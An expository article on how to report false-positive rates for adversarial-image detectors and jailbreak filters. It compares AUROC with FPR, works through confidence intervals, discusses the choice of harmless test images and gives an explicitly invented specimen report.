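An operator who has set a threshold needs to know how many false alarms it will cause in use. Published results often give too little information to work this out, because many researchers summarise a detector by its AUROC or its accuracy on equal numbers of harmless and attacked images. Neither figure gives the false-positive rate (FPR) at a particular threshold.

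### Same AUROC, different false alarms

Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless images. Detector A scores 950 of the attacks above every harmless image and the other 50 no differently from harmless images. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Detector B scores 2,500 harmless images, perhaps the heavily compressed ones, above every attack and the rest below every attack. Its AUROC is also 0.975, because every attack outscores 97.5% of harmless images.

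| FPR | False alarms | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 95% | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 0% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 95% | 100% |

B is slightly better for a service that can tolerate an FPR of 5%, but useless for one that needs 0.1%. Wan and Yang therefore also measure the area under the ROC curve only from an FPR of 0 to 0.1%, and divide it by 0.001. This gives the average detection rate over that range, which would be about 0.95 for A and 0 for B.

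*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) relies mostly on AUROC to evaluate a detector that measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts. It gives detection rates at a fixed 5% FPR only when comparing versions of the detector. The full version's AUROC was only four points higher than the simplest version's (0.987 versus 0.947), but it caught 92.85% of attacks rather than 74.10%.

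SelfGuard, the jailbreak filter of Jing and colleagues, had an AUROC of at least 0.977 on three standard test sets. They also give its precision and detection rate at five thresholds. Those figures fit a test on 218 harmful and 218 harmless inputs, which makes it possible to calculate the FPR:

| Threshold | Harmful inputs caught | Precision | FPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 74.7% | 34% |
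| 0.35 | 100% | 85.2% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 98.2% | 87.7% | 14% |
| 0.45 | 91.7% | 94.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

Despite its high AUROC, the filter misses almost a third of harmful inputs when its FPR is about 1%. Jing and colleagues consider a threshold of 0.45 the balanced choice. At that threshold, precision is 94.3% when half of all inputs are harmful, but it would be about 1.6% if one in 1,000 were.

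### Accuracy on a half-and-half test

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, present a detector that takes 51 measurements of an image, mostly of its frequencies and edges, and passes them to a small classifier. For each type of attack, they used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 harmless images and kept a fifth for testing. Against the one-step attack, the best version classified 99.75% of the test images correctly, or about three errors in 1,200.

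On an equal mix, accuracy is the average of two rates:

accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

An accuracy of 99.75% doesn't show which kind of error the detector made. If all three errors were false alarms, the false positive rate was 0.5%, and about five in six alarms would be false in a service where one image in 1,000 is an attack. If all three were missed attacks, the detector raised no false alarms in the test. Confusion matrices, which Yang and colleagues put in an appendix, show the two kinds of error separately. In the same service, a program that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9%, which is higher than 99.75%.

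Accuracy can also reveal a badly placed cut-off, which AUROC does not measure. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector on a repeated-step attack and tested it on a different kind of attack, the AUROC was 0.998 but the accuracy was only 91.60%. The detector still ranked nearly every attack above nearly every harmless image, but its cut-off did not separate the two groups as well as the ranking allowed.

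### How much can a small count show?

If a detector raises no alarms on n harmless images, the 95% upper limit on its true FPR is the rate p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector raises no alarms on n harmless images, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. At that rate, n images in a row would pass without an alarm one time in twenty. A detector with no alarms in 2,000 images could therefore still have a true rate of about 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a day on a million harmless images a day.

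When a detector raises some false alarms, similar reasoning also gives a lower limit. SelfGuard raised 8 on 218 mismatched image-text pairs (3.67%). The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 7.1%, because a count of eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7.1%, and a count of eight or more would be equally rare if it were 1.6%. Two versions of a rival filter raised 10 and 11 false alarms on the same inputs, so this test gives little reason to prefer SelfGuard for mismatched inputs.

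Larger tests narrow the range of plausible true rates. Wan and Yang report an upper limit of 0.0372% for VoteAlign, which raised 27 false alarms in 100,000 images. The same calculation gives about 0.106% for the best rival, which raised 89, so its true rate could be slightly above the 0.1% target even though its observed rate was below it. Yun and colleagues observed a rate of 5.58%, with an interval of 4.98% to 6.25% that barely includes their 5% target.

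These limits account for chance but not for a change in the kind of image. Like the threshold rules, they are valid only for independent images, so 100 photographs compressed in ten ways don't count as 1,000 independent images.

### Which harmless images?

A narrow interval around the false-alarm rate is little help if the harmless test images are too easy. Hill's tool for spotting AI-edited photographs flagged none of 200 mildly processed copies, but in a harsher test with 25 photographs it flagged every centre-cropped copy. Whether the tool tolerates "ordinary processing" depends on what that processing includes, so a report needs to name each distortion and its strength.

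When Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on harmless but unusual text inputs, such as long questions and prompts written to a template, it flagged 44 of 218 (20.18%).

The harmless test images also have to be new to the detector. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) sets its threshold so that every clean image passes, which guarantees an FPR of zero on those images, and it apparently uses the same images for the test. With 10,000 images the error is probably small, since a threshold at the highest score should flag only about one in 10,000 new, similar images. With 100 images it would flag about one in 100, and the reported FPR would still be zero.

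Yun and colleagues avoid this by using separate sets of harmless images to build the detector, put its scores on a common scale, set the threshold and measure the FPR. Wan and Yang also compared the original files to make sure that no image was in two groups, but they acknowledge that earlier reports used the same test images. Developers who see one version's results before designing the next can gradually fit a detector to the test images, even if they never train on them.

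### How six recent papers report harmless inputs

The table compares the main results of six papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Paper | Harmless inputs | Harmless changes | Strength of the changes | Threshold | Interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 6,002 images | Unknown processing | Estimated JPEG quality | Fixed at 0.5 | No |
| Yun and colleagues | 5,000 images | Contrast, brightness, blur, noise, pixelation | Exact only in a separate noise test | Original and reset | Yes, for undistorted images |
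| Wan and Yang | 100,000 photographs and 2,000 images from each of three other collections | New subjects; transformed images in an appendix | – | Original and reset | Upper limit |
| Jing and colleagues | 218 image-text pairs per set | Mismatched pairs, sensitive wording, role-play, unusual prompts | – | From validation data | No |
| Yang and colleagues | About 600 images per attack | None | – | The classifier's own | No |
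| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 15% of each of three collections | None | – | From validation data | No |

All six judge inputs one at a time, unlike the batch method of Zhou and colleagues.

Wan and Yang come closest to what an operator needs. They state a low target FPR, test enough images to check it, and show how many attacks the detectors miss after the threshold is reset. Kim and colleagues use the most realistic harmless images, but they give uncertainty intervals only for their AUROCs. Their highest FPR, 87.2%, comes from 556 images, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way, which is much less than the uncertainty about the images' quality and labels.

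### A minimum report

The essential results fit on one page. The example below describes an invented detector for a service that accepts photographs. The counts and detection rates are made up, and the 95% confidence intervals and precision are calculated from them.

| What to report | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Response to an alarm | The service asks for another photograph, and a person checks after a second alarm |
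| Threshold | From 20,000 clean photographs, for an FPR of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Attacks caught at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% | 82% and 91% of attacks that ignore the detector; 35% and 48% of adaptive attacks |
| Attacks caught after JPEG compression at quality 70, same threshold | 64% of attacks that ignore the detector |
| FPR, clean photographs | 14 of 20,000: 0.07% (0.04% to 0.12%) |
| FPR, JPEG quality 90 | 10 of 5,000: 0.2% (0.1% to 0.4%) |
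| FPR, JPEG quality 70 | 60 of 5,000: 1.2% (0.9% to 1.5%) |
| FPR, JPEG quality 50 | 450 of 5,000: 9.0% (8.2% to 9.8%) |
| FPR, random noise of 8/255 | 0 of 5,000: 0% (up to 0.07%) |
| FPR, crop to the central 80% | 25 of 5,000: 0.5% (0.3% to 0.7%) |
| FPR, real uploads, one per user | 120 of 10,000: 1.2% (1.0% to 1.4%) |
| Precision on real uploads | 41% if 1 in 100 is an attack; 6.4% if 1 in 1,000; 0.07% if 10 in a million |
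| After resetting the threshold on other real uploads | FPR of 8 in 10,000: 0.08% (0.03% to 0.16%); attacks caught fall from 82% to 61% |

All the FPRs above the last row use the same threshold. If an operator expects one attack in 1,000 uploads, the result for clean photographs implies that 54% of alarms are real. The result for real uploads lowers this to 6.4%. Resetting the threshold raises it to 43%, but the detector then misses another 21 of every 100 attacks. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on the response in the top row.

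A report on a purifier would give the damage rate in place of the FPR.

### Guidance on testing

Some guidance exists for the opposite mistake, missed attacks. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues propose a way to check whether the attacks in a test were strong enough. They replace the last part of the classifier so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial version within the attacker's budget, then run the original attack on the modified classifier. If the attack can't find this version, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

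An attack on a detector has to pass two such checks. The first requires it to find an adversarial image that the detector misses, and the second requires one that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one check but shouldn't pass both. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied their method to 13 published defences, the original tests of 11 failed.

The method checks the attacks, but researchers could adapt it to check the harmless images. They usually have the clean original of every test image, so they could run the same test on a deliberately crude detector that flags any image that differs from its original. If the crude detector scores well, the harmless images are too clean to show whether a serious detector responds to attacks specifically or to any disturbance.

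### Privacy, cost and other objections

Real uploads are private, and a developer may have no right to share them. A service can run the detector on its own computers and publish only the counts, but outsiders would have to trust those counts or send an auditor. Someone also has to look at users' flagged photographs, because a few may be attacks rather than false alarms. Volunteers could instead send their own pictures through a range of phones and apps. Other researchers could then repeat the test, but the pictures would probably be less varied than real uploads.

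The time needed for testing is a weaker objection, at least for computing. The full detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far takes about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip. At that speed, testing 5,000 photographs at 20 distortion settings would take about 49 minutes. VoteAlign adds only 2.6 milliseconds to classification time. Human review takes longer, but at a minute each, the 120 alarms on real uploads in the specimen would take two hours.

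Detailed results could also help attackers, for example by showing that the detector misses more attacks at JPEG quality 70. A developer could reasonably share detection rates for each distortion only with customers and auditors. Withholding the false positive rates would give much less protection, because anyone can estimate them by uploading compressed photographs and seeing how the service responds.

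If the list of test distortions is fixed, developers may also prepare their detectors only for those distortions. Yun and colleagues' detector shows the risk, since a threshold set using only noise flagged most cropped images. Evaluators could keep a few distortions secret until the developer has finished the detector.
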